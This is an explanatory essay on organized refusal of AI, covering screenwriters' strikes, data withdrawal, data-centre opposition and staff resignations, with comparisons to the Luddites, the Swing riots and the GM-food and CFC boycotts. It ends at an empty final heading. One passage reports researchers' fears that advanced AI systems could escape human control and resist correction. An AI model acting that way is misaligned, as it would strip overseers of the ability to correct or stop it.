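# Organized Refusal of AI: Can It Constrain the Technology or Protect Those Who Refuse?

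## What organized refusal is and what it could achieve

Organized refusal of artificial intelligence (AI) is a joint decision not to use, build, supply, host or obey it, kept up by shared rules or by an organization. Screenwriters have gone on strike over AI, artists have taken their pictures off the web to keep them out of training data, and residents have fought the data centres that run AI. English textile workers fought machinery on similar grounds two centuries ago.

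Organized refusal of AI might change what companies build, and it might protect the people who refuse, but it can do one without the other. A county may keep out a data centre without changing AI models, and a religious community may keep its own children off chatbots even if the industry carries on as before.

### What counts as refusal

A refusal community is a group with a lasting identity that practises organized refusal, unlike scattered individuals who happen not to use a technology. Such groups usually practise selective adoption, which means they collectively decide to accept some uses of a technology and forbid others. The familiar example is the Old Order Amish of North America, whose churches decide together which machines their members may own.

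Most people who do without a technology are not refusing it in this sense. *Non-user* (Sweidan and Ejercito, 2022), a glossary entry for internet researchers, divides non-use into voluntary and involuntary. Involuntary non-users include people who lack a connection or the necessary skills, and people whose government blocks the service. The entry calls organized boycotts "a collectivised form of voluntary non-use". Organized refusal is similar but broader, because workers can also decline to build a technology, and towns can decline to host it, even if they use it themselves.

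Private dislike is not enough either. Blair Attard-Frost, a fellow at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, argues in a Computer Weekly article that opting out on personal grounds does not challenge anyone's control over AI unless it is part of a broader effort. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) likewise argues that one user withholding consent does not change how a company collects personal data.

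The line between refusal and a call for better regulation is harder to draw. In *AI resistance* (2025), an article from the Berlin internet-research institute HIIG, Can Şimşek uses "resistance" for nearly everything from scholarly critique to strikes, whether it aims to reform AI or to oppose it. "Refusal" is narrower and more useful here because refusers get their power from withholding something. More than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter in 2025 with demands about energy, surveillance and a say for staff, but signing a letter does not by itself withhold anything. Hollywood writers did withhold their scripts when they went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI.

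### Five levers and their bypasses

A lever is something developers need and refusers can withhold. Bypass happens when developers get the same thing from other people, other places or machines.

| Lever | Who holds it | What developers lose | The obvious bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Engineers, data labellers, staff of firms that adopt AI | Skill and working time | Hire other people, move the work abroad, automate it |
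| Custom | Individuals, schools, companies, public bodies | Revenue, feedback, reach | Find other customers, or build AI into products people already have |
| Data | Artists, writers, publishers, website owners, users | Training material | Use other copies, other suppliers or machine-made data |
| Sites | Residents, landowners, local councils | Land, power and water for data centres | Build in another county or country |
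| Political consent | Voters and their representatives | Legal permission, subsidies, public contracts | Lobby, fund rival candidates, move to a friendlier jurisdiction |

Some levers are stronger than others. Households pay AI companies less than the popularity of chatbots suggests. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites bank card data in which about 2% of US households pay for a generative AI subscription. Most people who quit would deprive the companies of attention and data, but not of subscription fees.

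Companies can also arrange in advance to get around refusal. Google's contract with the Israeli government for Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing deal, bars the company from withdrawing its services. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) judge in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* that this made employees' protests ineffective. Sometimes users get around restrictions themselves. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, programmers' output dropped and then recovered as they found ways round the ban, according to research cited in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025).

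Pi and colleagues compared 43 cases in which workers, residents or other affected people made explicit demands of those who run AI systems. Four of the disputes ended within a year, including one over an algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. In all four, the harm was immediate and the institution had an easy substitute for the system. Three other campaigns were visible and well supported but achieved little: the protests against Nimbus, a challenge to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro, and a 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development. In these, the harm lay mostly in the future, and the demand conflicted with something the institution badly wanted. The cases come largely from press reports, court papers and an incident database, so they probably include few failures that drew little attention. Still, the comparison suggests that refusers do best when their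 opponent can easily replace the system, and worst when it doesn't need their cooperation.

### Constraint and counterfactual influence

A constraint is a change in a technology's course that refusal causes. It can take four forms:

- a stop, as when the British government withdrew the grading algorithm after students protested;
- a delay, which is what the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted and did not get;
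- a redirection, as when Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, after its employees objected;
- a condition on use, such as the contract terms that protect employees of the crowdfunding company Kickstarter from replacement by generative AI.

The word "causes" hides most of the difficulty, because companies also abandon projects for reasons of their own. Counterfactual influence is the probability of an outcome with the refusal minus its probability without it:

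influence = P(outcome with refusal) − P(outcome without refusal)

In a hypothetical case, a company plans a data centre, and the project has a 30% chance of collapsing even without opposition, for lack of money or grid capacity. An organized campaign raises that chance to 70%. The campaign's influence is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, or 40 percentage points, though the campaigners will be tempted to take full credit if the project collapses.

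If the outcome is instead that the company never builds this capacity anywhere, and the company moves nine out of ten cancelled projects to another site, the probability is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07 with the campaign and 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 without it. The campaign's influence shrinks to four percentage points. The residents may have everything they wanted even though the supply of computing power has hardly changed.

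### Frontier AI and the fear of catastrophe

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. The best known are OpenAI with ChatGPT, Google with Gemini and Anthropic with Claude. Their engineers train a model on enormous quantities of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they cannot tell from the code what it will do in a new situation. Some researchers, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, fear that systems more capable than people could escape human control, and that this could even lead to human extinction. This would be worse than an ordinary accident because a system able to outwit its overseers might also resist correction. "Once control is lost, it may not be possible to regain it," Matilda da Rui of the campaign group PauseAI argues in *Pause before you leap* (2026), a feature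 in the Indian science magazine Shaastra. Da Rui also describes a slower danger, in which people who no longer matter to the economy lose their political influence as well. Critics call such fears paranoid and complain that they feed the industry's hype.

Many refusers want to protect something more immediate, such as a job, a drawing or a water supply, and their success might not make a catastrophe less likely. A safety-relevant constituency is an organized public whose demands, if met, would lower the risk of catastrophic harm from AI. PauseAI, which has chapters in 15 countries, aims to be one. It wants to hold back highly capable general-purpose systems until people can control them safely. Counties that object to noise and water use might become one unintentionally, if enough of them did so. However, PauseAI's demand has both features that went with failure in the comparison by Pi and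 colleagues. The harm is anticipated, and the frontier companies have no cheap substitute for what they are asked to give up.

### Who refuses, and who merely does without

People have organized or acted against AI almost everywhere it affects the public. The artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) decline to use generative AI or remove their art from searchable platforms. Fan-fiction writers campaign against platforms that host copies of their work taken without consent, and some web developers trap data-gathering bots in endless mazes of pages. Citizen groups in Mumbai and Visakhapatnam have protested against proposed data centres. Most of these efforts formed around a single grievance, and few have the lasting identity of a refusal community.

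A much larger number of people do not use AI, though estimates of how many depend on the question asked. Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) found that 26.5% of 1,000 US adults polled in July never used AI in daily life. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 51% of 5,119 adults surveyed in February never used a chatbot, with the share rising from 34% among adults under 30 to 77% among those 65 and over. Yet *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May that 65% of adults had used a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in the past week. Three months of growth can hardly explain the gap, so no single figure deserves much weight.

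It is clearer that AI use is growing. Rainie and Anderson's figure was 52% in early 2025. NORC (2026) found that the share of adults who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from roughly half in April 2025 to 38% that November. Google's chief executive announced in August 2026 that Gemini had passed a billion monthly users worldwide, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*. The research firm Sensor Tower had reported the same number for ChatGPT's app in June, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

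People mostly give personal reasons for not using AI, rather than reasons tied to a movement. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 60% of non-users named lack of interest as a major reason, 54% named worry about their personal information, and 45% named distrust of the answers. The survey also found that 29% did not know how to use a chatbot. In Italy, Savoldi and colleagues found that about 40% of non-users named a lack of knowledge or skill as an obstacle, though the respondents were volunteers and do not represent the country.

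Some Americans who don't use AI have public-spirited reasons. In Verasight's *"I don't need it" is the top reason Americans skip AI*, a 2025 survey of 517 non-users, 26.7% named effects on society and 11.7% named effects on the environment. If the first proportion still held among the 26.5% who never used AI in July 2026, about 7% of US adults would be abstaining at least partly for society's sake. This is a rough estimate that combines two different samples, and it doesn't measure how many of these people are organized.

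Only 3% of the non-users surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues gave fear of other people's judgement as a major reason for not using AI. That share ought to be much higher in a community that kept its members off AI by a shared rule. Most non-users also don't need a rule to keep them away for now, since 67% thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

### Two maps of the resistance

In April 2026, *The three realities of AI*, published by the US news outlet Axios, sorted people into power users, doubters and resisters. Power users run AI agents around the clock, while doubters still think of glitchy chatbots and have not tried the full capabilities. Resisters understand AI, believe they know where it is heading and want no part of it. The scheme is useful because it separates rejection from ignorance, but it has no obvious place for the uninterested, who are the most common kind of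 non-user. It also defines resistance by conviction and does not require anyone to act together. Its examples of resisters include a man arrested on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, although lone violence is not organized refusal.

The AI Resist List, a public database launched in May 2026, records acts of resistance to AI rather than attitudes toward it. The journalist Karen Hao led the project with the Distributed AI Research Institute, the British charity We and AI, and the Refugee Law Lab at York University in Canada. According to Hao's launch note, which appears in *Karen Hao's AI Resist List* (spitevillage, 2026), the database opened with roughly 30 examples of resistance and eight "possible futures".

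Its makers sort the cases by the "pillar of support" each one targets. Ruth and Meyers (2026), who both worked on the project, name nine pillars in *Tech Futures*: narratives, funding, data, resource extraction, data centres, labour, adoption, surveillance and policy. Six of these correspond to the five levers, because data centres and resource extraction both count as sites. The omission of funding is a gap in the table above, since investors could withhold capital, although few of the groups on the list have much of it.

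*Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) offers a second scheme, which sorts responses to AI by what people do. Its four modes overlap, and the scheme is deliberately broad enough to include much that is not refusal. In Chile, residents of Quilicura spent 12 hours answering 25,000 prompts by hand through a website made to look like a chatbot. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own speech-recognition tool based on community consent, which is closer to selective adoption than to refusal. Students and teachers at the South Island School in Hong Kong are refusing more plainly, by removing the big technology companies' products from their classrooms.

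In *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, Molnar (2026) says that the team contacted every initiative before publication and, with one exception, listed only those that consented. Nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region come from outside the rich Western countries. The makers call the list a sample, and Molnar does not argue that resistance always succeeds. The list is good evidence that refusal takes many forms, but it does not show how often refusal works.

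### Why complete abstention is hard

A person can choose never to open a chatbot, but avoiding AI altogether is harder because companies now build it into products people already use. Google places AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above many search results. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* that 60% of US adults read these summaries, more than use chatbots. Some of those readers presumably consider themselves non-users. Microsoft has built AI features into Windows 11, and some owners of older machines have declined to upgrade for that reason.

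Work further limits people's choice about whether to use AI. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) describes artists under pressure from employers, clients and the companies that make their drawing software. Some had to use generative AI against their wishes. Simone Robutti of the Tech Workers Coalition told Shaastra that software workers pretend to use AI to satisfy their managers.

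In other settings, the person affected is not the user. Banks run machine-learning models over loan applications and payments to estimate risk and catch fraud, and customers usually cannot ask for an account without them. Hiring works the same way. Job applicants in the United States have brought a collective lawsuit alleging that Workday's screening software discriminated against them by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied the software and that employers made the decisions. The court rejected that argument, but the case remains unresolved. Pi and colleagues point out that the alleged harm is spread over thousands of applicants and many employers. An applicant who has never used a chatbot can still be screened by such a tool at one employer after another, often without knowing it, and can be sure of avoiding it only by not applying.

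## Refusal by workers, from the Luddites to AI laboratory staff

A job applicant has little to withhold, but employees can stop working, and if the owner cannot replace them, the business stops too. Their leverage therefore depends mostly on how hard they are to replace. An owner who can hire strike-breakers, or buy a machine that does the job, loses some output but stays in business.

Workers in eighteenth-century Britain broke equipment, such as a colliery's winding gear, so that strike-breakers could not use it. In *The machine breakers*, the historian Hobsbawm (1952) called the practice "collective bargaining by riot". It suited people who lived scattered among villages, had no strike funds and could hardly picket one another's cottages. The town clerk of Nottingham explained in 1814 that knitters who owned their looms could hurt an employer by stopping work. But most firms rented looms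 to their knitters and controlled them that way, he said, so the knitters' best weapon was to destroy the looms. The threat often worked. Northumberland miners who burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s won a sizeable pay rise. In 1829 a leading colliery manager told a House of Lords committee that he did not think owners in the north-east could cut wages without endangering their mines.

### The Luddites

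The Luddites were English textile workers who raided workshops and mills in the 1810s. They took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, smashed two stocking frames a generation earlier. The raids began near Nottingham in March 1811 and reached Yorkshire and Lancashire within two years.

The Luddites' demands varied by trade. The framework knitters of the Midlands accepted the ordinary knitting frame, which they used in their own work, but objected to "wide" frames, on which employers made cheap and inferior goods, and to employers who cut their pay rates. Their letters appealed to the Company of Framework Knitters, a recognized body that already negotiated with employers. In Lancashire, weavers attacked steam-powered looms, and some of their letters also asked for higher minimum wages and an end to child labour. The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed the nap from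 finished cloth by hand, had the clearest case against a machine, because gig mills and shearing frames did their job.

The popular picture of the Luddites as enemies of all machinery is wrong, especially for the Midlands, where Hobsbawm held that the raids were not directed against new machinery at all. Rioters in Lancashire had been just as selective a generation earlier. Between 1778 and 1780, they spared spinning jennies of up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. This comes close to selective adoption, though the rioters imposed it by force.

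The government deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808, and Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812. Mill owners shot at attackers, and four Luddites led by George Mellor ambushed and killed a Yorkshire mill owner, William Horsfall. One of the four turned informer and the other three were hanged. At a mass trial in York in January 1813, the government charged more than 60 men, many of whom had nothing to do with the movement. Thirty were acquitted, but others were executed or sent to penal colonies. The raids soon dwindled, though machine-breakers attacked a lace works in Loughborough in 1816. An unemployed stocking-maker, probably a former Luddite, led the Pentrich rising of 1817, but it was a general revolt that had little to do with machines.

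The Luddites had local support. Nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced any of them, though many small masters must have known who had broken their frames. They lost because the state was willing to do almost anything to protect the machines. Timing also worked against machine-breakers generally. Hobsbawm pointed out that owners tended to bring in machines when trade was good and few people felt threatened. By the time trade worsened, the owners had trained new workers to run the machines, so the old workers could no longer put pressure on them by refusing to work.

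Workers with scarce skills could delay the introduction of machinery. The cloth-finishers of Wiltshire, who did the same work as the Yorkshire croppers, rioted in 1802. Petitioners in 1816 recalled that Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war with France, and lamented that more were now appearing every day. This suggests a delay of about a dozen years in one town.

### The Swing riots and the threshing machine

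Farm labourers had none of the croppers' advantages. Threshing, the beating of grain from its husk, was unskilled work that supplied up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold and a water-driven one tenfold. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to smash the machines, and the disturbances spread across 45 counties. The rioters burned farm buildings and sent threatening letters in the name of a mythical Captain Swing. They had attacked 514 threshing machines by the end of the year. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

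Historians have also blamed the riots on hunger, Irish immigration, poor relief and news of revolution in Paris. In 2015 Joel Mokyr and colleagues argued that others had greatly exaggerated the role of fear of machines in both the Luddite and the Swing disturbances. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested the link between threshing machines and riots across 9,674 parishes. They identified machines from official farming surveys and from advertisements, usually for farm sales or leases, in 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830. They then matched the parishes to a database of riots. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a known threshing machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

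That comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers in restless districts may have been afraid to buy machines, which would hide part of the effect, and some third factor might have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that influenced where farmers used machines but had no other connection with unrest, and chose soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Machines were half as common in places with only heavy soil as in places with none. Heavy soil showed no relation to poor relief, population density or unrest before 1830, but parishes with heavy soil had markedly fewer riots from 1830 to 1832.

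By this method, each additional machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in a simple regression. Some of this wide gap probably comes from patchy records, since rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes and only 36 of those had ever appeared in an advertisement for one. The result is good evidence that the machines caused riots, but much weaker evidence of how many riots they caused.

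The study also found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes close to a manufacturing town as in remote ones. Caprettini and Voth, who call the finding suggestive, attribute it to labourers leaving for work in town instead of rioting. If they are right, the people most likely to fight a machine are those who can't find other work, and they are also the easiest to replace.

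Despite their weak position, these labourers may have resisted machines more successfully than the Luddites did. Their wage gains soon vanished, but Hobsbawm judged that threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". Later statistical work by Caprettini and Voth supports this view. In *Rage against the machines* (2018), a brief for the UBS Center at the University of Zurich, they reported that farmers in riot areas afterwards avoided several kinds of new machines, and that fewer inventors there took out patents. They estimated that parishes at an average distance from the riots adopted 42% more labour-saving machinery between 1832 and 1853 than parishes where riots had occurred. They left this result out of the main text of their 2020 article, which is a reason to treat it with caution. The estimate also covers the two decades as a whole, so it doesn't show when the machines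 returned. A local delay of some years seems likely, but nobody has measured its length.

Farmers' doubts help to explain the delay. In Wiltshire some farmers left their machines in the open for the crowd to destroy. Many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, until Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, reminded the magistrates that machines had the same legal protection as other property. A farmer who gave up a threshing machine could return to hand threshing the same winter, at wages that were still very low. In the modern AI disputes that Pi and colleagues compared, refusers also did best when their opponent could easily do without the system. Hobsbawm could not tell how much of the delay was due to the rioters and how much to employers' reluctance to use the machines, so how much difference the labourers made remains unknown.

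Their influence on politics is easier to trace. Britain's 1831 general election was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform, which the Whigs supported and the Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the 1831 election results with those of 1830. The riots had spread along the roads from Kent, so Aidt and Franck also used travel time from the first outbreak to separate the effect of the riots from that of local politics. Their most cautious estimate is that the riots explain about half of the reformers' gain in seats. Other methods gave effects two to five times as large, enough to account for the whole gain.

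The riots seem to have influenced frightened voters rather than sitting politicians. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) studies a House of Commons vote in March 1831, which the reformers won by 302 to 301. It finds that violent unrest in towns had some influence on members and rural unrest had none. The reform became law in 1832 and roughly doubled the electorate, from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, by giving the vote to better-off householders and tenant farmers. The labourers got nothing from it, although they had helped the Whigs win. The same Whig politicians had suppressed their riots.

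### What Hollywood's writers won and kept

Screenwriters are much harder to replace than threshers, and they have a union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA). It bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the studios. The guild's 2023 strike was only partly about AI. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), the settlement also dealt with wages, health and pension contributions, and the residuals writers earn when streaming services show their work.

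The guild sought limits on the studios' use of AI, not a ban. Under the settlement, studios must tell writers when any material they hand over comes wholly or partly from AI, and AI cannot receive a writing credit (Fortune, 2023). A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require it, according to LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*.

Without the contract, a studio could generate a rough screenplay by machine and then hire a writer to fix it for a rewrite fee and a smaller share of the credit. WGA's *Know Your Rights*, a guide for members, explains that the contract prevents this by not counting AI text as source material. The person who reworks the text is therefore the first writer and is paid accordingly. Studios may still generate drafts, but the contract constrains their use of AI by making it much less profitable to replace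 writers.

All the 2023 protections survived their first renegotiation, and the 2026 contract adds one, according to the WGA's summary. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must now notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. Members ratified the deal in April by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGA (2026).

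The right to discuss payment does not guarantee any. People who knew of the talks told TheWrap (*Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*) that the studios refused to set a rate because none of them was about to license scripts in this way. Disney's partnership with OpenAI had recently collapsed after OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora. The guild was also in a weaker bargaining position than in 2023. Studios had commissioned fewer films and series since the strike, fewer writers had work, and the union's health plan had lost $122 million of its reserves in two years. The studios offered a record $280 million for the plan and got a four-year contract, breaking a three-year cycle that dated from the 1940s. The two sides settled after three weeks, without a strike.

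The writers therefore have no scheduled chance to reopen the AI terms before May 2030, a long time in this field. The contract governs how a studio may use AI on scripts it commissions, but lets the studio decide how many to commission. It has given working writers real and durable protection, but it does less for writers the studios no longer hire, and it binds only the companies that sign it.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

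Writers can set conditions for the use of AI in their trade, but a small group of engineers and researchers builds it. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, attributes this group's bargaining power to high demand for AI talent, a limited supply of skilled workers, and a shared professional culture. Google employees used that power in 2018, when they pressed the company to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google did not renew the contract. It also cancelled Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, after at least one senior scientist resigned over it.

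These are still the best-known victories of technology staff over their employers, and there have been fewer since. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, argues that the companies learned from them, retaliating more against activists and writing contracts that, like Google's for Project Nimbus, left the companies no way to give in to staff. Reis likewise sees signs that AI companies now take on more military work with less resistance from staff.

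Abdalla searched US newspapers for reports of employee protest at Google and Microsoft and found 153 actions between the late 1980s and March 2025. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell, perhaps because employers cracked down or because editors lost interest. Anonymous leaks made up 22% of the total, petitions and other quiet internal protests another 22%, and lawsuits 16%. Few of these involved withholding labour. Working conditions were the most common cause, at 28%, while war and the treatment of Palestinians together accounted for 14%.

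Even the victories are hard to attribute to workers' refusal. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) examined why organizations abandon AI systems, using published literature, an incident database and a survey of practitioners. They listed employee resistance alongside missing data, high costs, weak performance, legal risk and changed priorities, and found that the decisive reasons often had nothing to do with ethics. Maven is a stronger case than most because Google had a willing customer in the Pentagon. But the staff could remove only Google's contribution, and the Pentagon remained free to hire another company.

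### Leaving the AI laboratories

In 2026 some people who worked on frontier AI quit. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Coxon warned of human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reported that public attention to the risk surged afterwards. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

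Two resignations a few weeks apart are not yet organized refusal, but if enough people followed Bengio's appeal, scattered departures could become something closer to a boycott of the employers. The case for leaving is that the companies depend on a small pool of experts, and that a warning carries more weight from someone who gave up a job to deliver it.

The main objection to resigning is that it leaves fewer cautious people in the laboratory. Imagine a laboratory with 200 researchers, of whom 40 would object to an unsafe release. Half of the objectors resign, and the company replaces them from a pool of applicants in which one in 20 would object. The laboratory's output recovers, but it now has only 21 objectors, nearly half as many as before. The loss could be greater than the drop in numbers if those who leave held posts like Robinson's, where a careful person decides what the public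 learns about a model. Those who leave also can't report what the laboratory does afterwards, because they no longer see it.

The example assumes that the company can find 20 equally good replacements. If it can't, the departures slow its work, and simultaneous departures slow it more. The example also assumes that objectors inside the company change decisions, which the record of staff protest since 2018 does little to support. The disagreement between leavers and stayers is therefore largely about facts that differ from job to job. Someone with real authority over whether a model is released probably does more good by staying. A researcher who improves models but has no say over their release has a better case for leaving, particularly if colleagues leave too.

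Hollywood's writers, by contrast, stopped work together, kept their claim to their jobs and returned on new terms. A worker who resigns can withhold their labor only once, and the employer can then hire a replacement without conceding anything. Coxon's departure seems to have mattered mainly as a public warning. Staff who struck over a specific demand, such as an outside check before each release, could threaten to strike again. But a strike needs an organization, and few technology workers belong to a union.

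### When agents do the research

Even a well-organized strike would still depend on the owner being unable to replace the strikers, and AI laboratories are automating their own research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents were producing 3.1 days of research output for every day of work by its human staff (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

The three-quarters figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers it could do without. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, fixed infrastructure and monitored experiments. High-level planning was a small part of their work, and people decided what needed doing.

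If every researcher went on strike for a day and the agents could carry on alone, OpenAI would lose one of every 4.1 workdays of research, or about 24%. If the agents stopped for lack of instructions, it would lose all 4.1, and each striker would be withholding about four times as much work as before automation. Automation therefore weakens a strike only to the extent that agents can work without direction, and it can make a strike more powerful while they still need it.

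OpenAI's later figures suggest that its agents are becoming more independent. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, the company estimated that the agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

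A short walkout would therefore do less damage than in the spring. A training run that once needed people to watch it might well continue through a strike of a day or two. A strike of several weeks would still be disruptive, because agents that can complete some half-day tasks are far from able to run a research programme, and they still failed at more than half of those tasks. The engineers who keep models available to paying customers also remain hard to replace.

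Workers still have some leverage, but it is weakening and passing to fewer people, chiefly those who choose the research and those who keep the service running. A small group is easier to organize, but also easier for a company to win over with money and authority. Hobsbawm's point about timing applies to them as well. AI researchers are in great demand, and people in that position rarely feel an urgent need to organize. If they wait until agents can direct research as well as carry it out, they may end up in the same position as the hand workers after the owners had trained replacements.

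On the same weekend that OpenAI described its progress in automation, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose mandatory safety rules. Pachocki leads the research that a slowdown would restrain, and he made the appeal without refusing any work.

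## Refusal by customers and by the people whose data trains AI

An AI laboratory can hand research to AI agents, but it still needs people to pay for the results. Customers also risk much less than employees when they refuse, because cancelling a subscription doesn't endanger their jobs. But each customer withholds very little. In the consumer revolts over genetically modified food and spray cans, shoppers got much of what they wanted because the companies between them and the producers gave in first.

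### How Europe refused genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have added or altered, for instance to help the plants survive a weedkiller. World sales of GM seed rose from roughly $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Europeans paid little attention to the technology in the 1980s, and their governments had almost no rules for it before 1990.

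A trigger event is one that gets wide press coverage and turns latent worry into mass mobilization, and Europe had several in quick succession. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. The first GM crops reached European shops that year. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. The disease and the cloning left many people distrustful of official assurances about food and uneasy about biologists' work, though neither had anything to do with GM crops. Press coverage grew and became more hostile. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

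Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) food talked more about injustice than about risk. They called the food "Frankenfood" and the American seed company Monsanto "Monsatan". GM crops helped farmers and seed companies but offered shoppers almost nothing, and shoppers couldn't avoid GM soya because American exporters mixed it with ordinary soya. People could understand these objections without knowing any toxicology, and safety data couldn't resolve the objection that shoppers hadn't consented. Monsanto spent $5 million on a European advertising campaign in 1998, and opposition kept growing.

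In 1997 several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had already approved. In March 1998 the British frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products, and by the spring of 1999 the other big supermarkets and several food manufacturers had followed. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block new approvals until the EU adopted stricter rules. No law imposed this de facto moratorium, but the EU approved no new GM crop until 2004. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimates that protest raised the probability of this outcome by 30 to 50 percentage points.

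The effect on farming has lasted. EU farmers now plant less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, nearly all of it maize in Spain and Portugal, while American farmers plant more than 70 million. However, Europe still imports millions of tonnes of GM soya to feed its livestock, and shops don't have to label the resulting meat, milk and eggs as coming from GM-fed animals. The refusal kept GM crops out of most European fields and off ingredient lists, but producers elsewhere still sell large amounts to Europe.

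### Why a few retailers mattered more than millions of shoppers

In 1998, a shopper who wanted to avoid GM soya had to read the label on every biscuit and ready meal, and the label often didn't help. Even a determined shopper removed only one household's purchases from the market. A supermarket chain could remove GM soya from the shopping of all its customers, whether or not they cared, by telling its suppliers to find other soya.

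Supermarkets also had little reason to resist. Suppose GM ingredients save a chain 0.1% of its sales, and the chain earns a profit of 5% on what it sells. If customers who account for 2% of sales move to a competitor, the chain loses profit equal to 0.1% of its sales (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001), which cancels the saving even if the other customers have no opinion. Once Iceland had moved, every other chain had to fear that its own customers would notice.

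A handful of chains sold most of Britain's groceries, so campaigners needed to persuade only a few dozen executives, whom they could name and picket. The withdrawals also showed politicians that a ban would lose them few votes. They weren't the only cause of the bans, since the national bans of 1997 came first, but they made it harder for governments to back down.

The nearest equivalents for AI are employers, schools and public bodies that choose software for large numbers of people. Business customers brought in more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026). But a supermarket gained almost nothing from GM soya, whereas a company that buys AI usually expects it to save labour, and one angry customer in 50 will rarely outweigh that saving. Refusal by institutional buyers looks more promising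 where AI brings them little, as it may in a primary school, or where their own customers dislike it, as readers of illustrated books often do.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

The boycott of aerosol sprays had an even easier target. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were rising into the upper atmosphere and would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs to push deodorant, hairspray and polish out of cans and to cool refrigerators. Many Americans stopped buying sprays. In 1975 the household-goods company S. C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and the US government banned most CFC sprays from 1978.

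The companies that filled the cans could give up CFCs at little cost. Propane and butane also worked as propellants and were cheaper than CFCs, though flammable, and pump sprays and roll-on sticks needed no propellant. S. C. Johnson could keep selling the same polish. The chemical companies that made CFCs lost a market, but shoppers didn't deal with them directly.

Refrigeration, foam-making and electronics cleaning had no such cheap replacement. World production of CFCs dipped, then grew again in the 1980s as those uses expanded. The boycott had removed the use that was easiest to replace, but it took a treaty between governments, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, to limit the rest.

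### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

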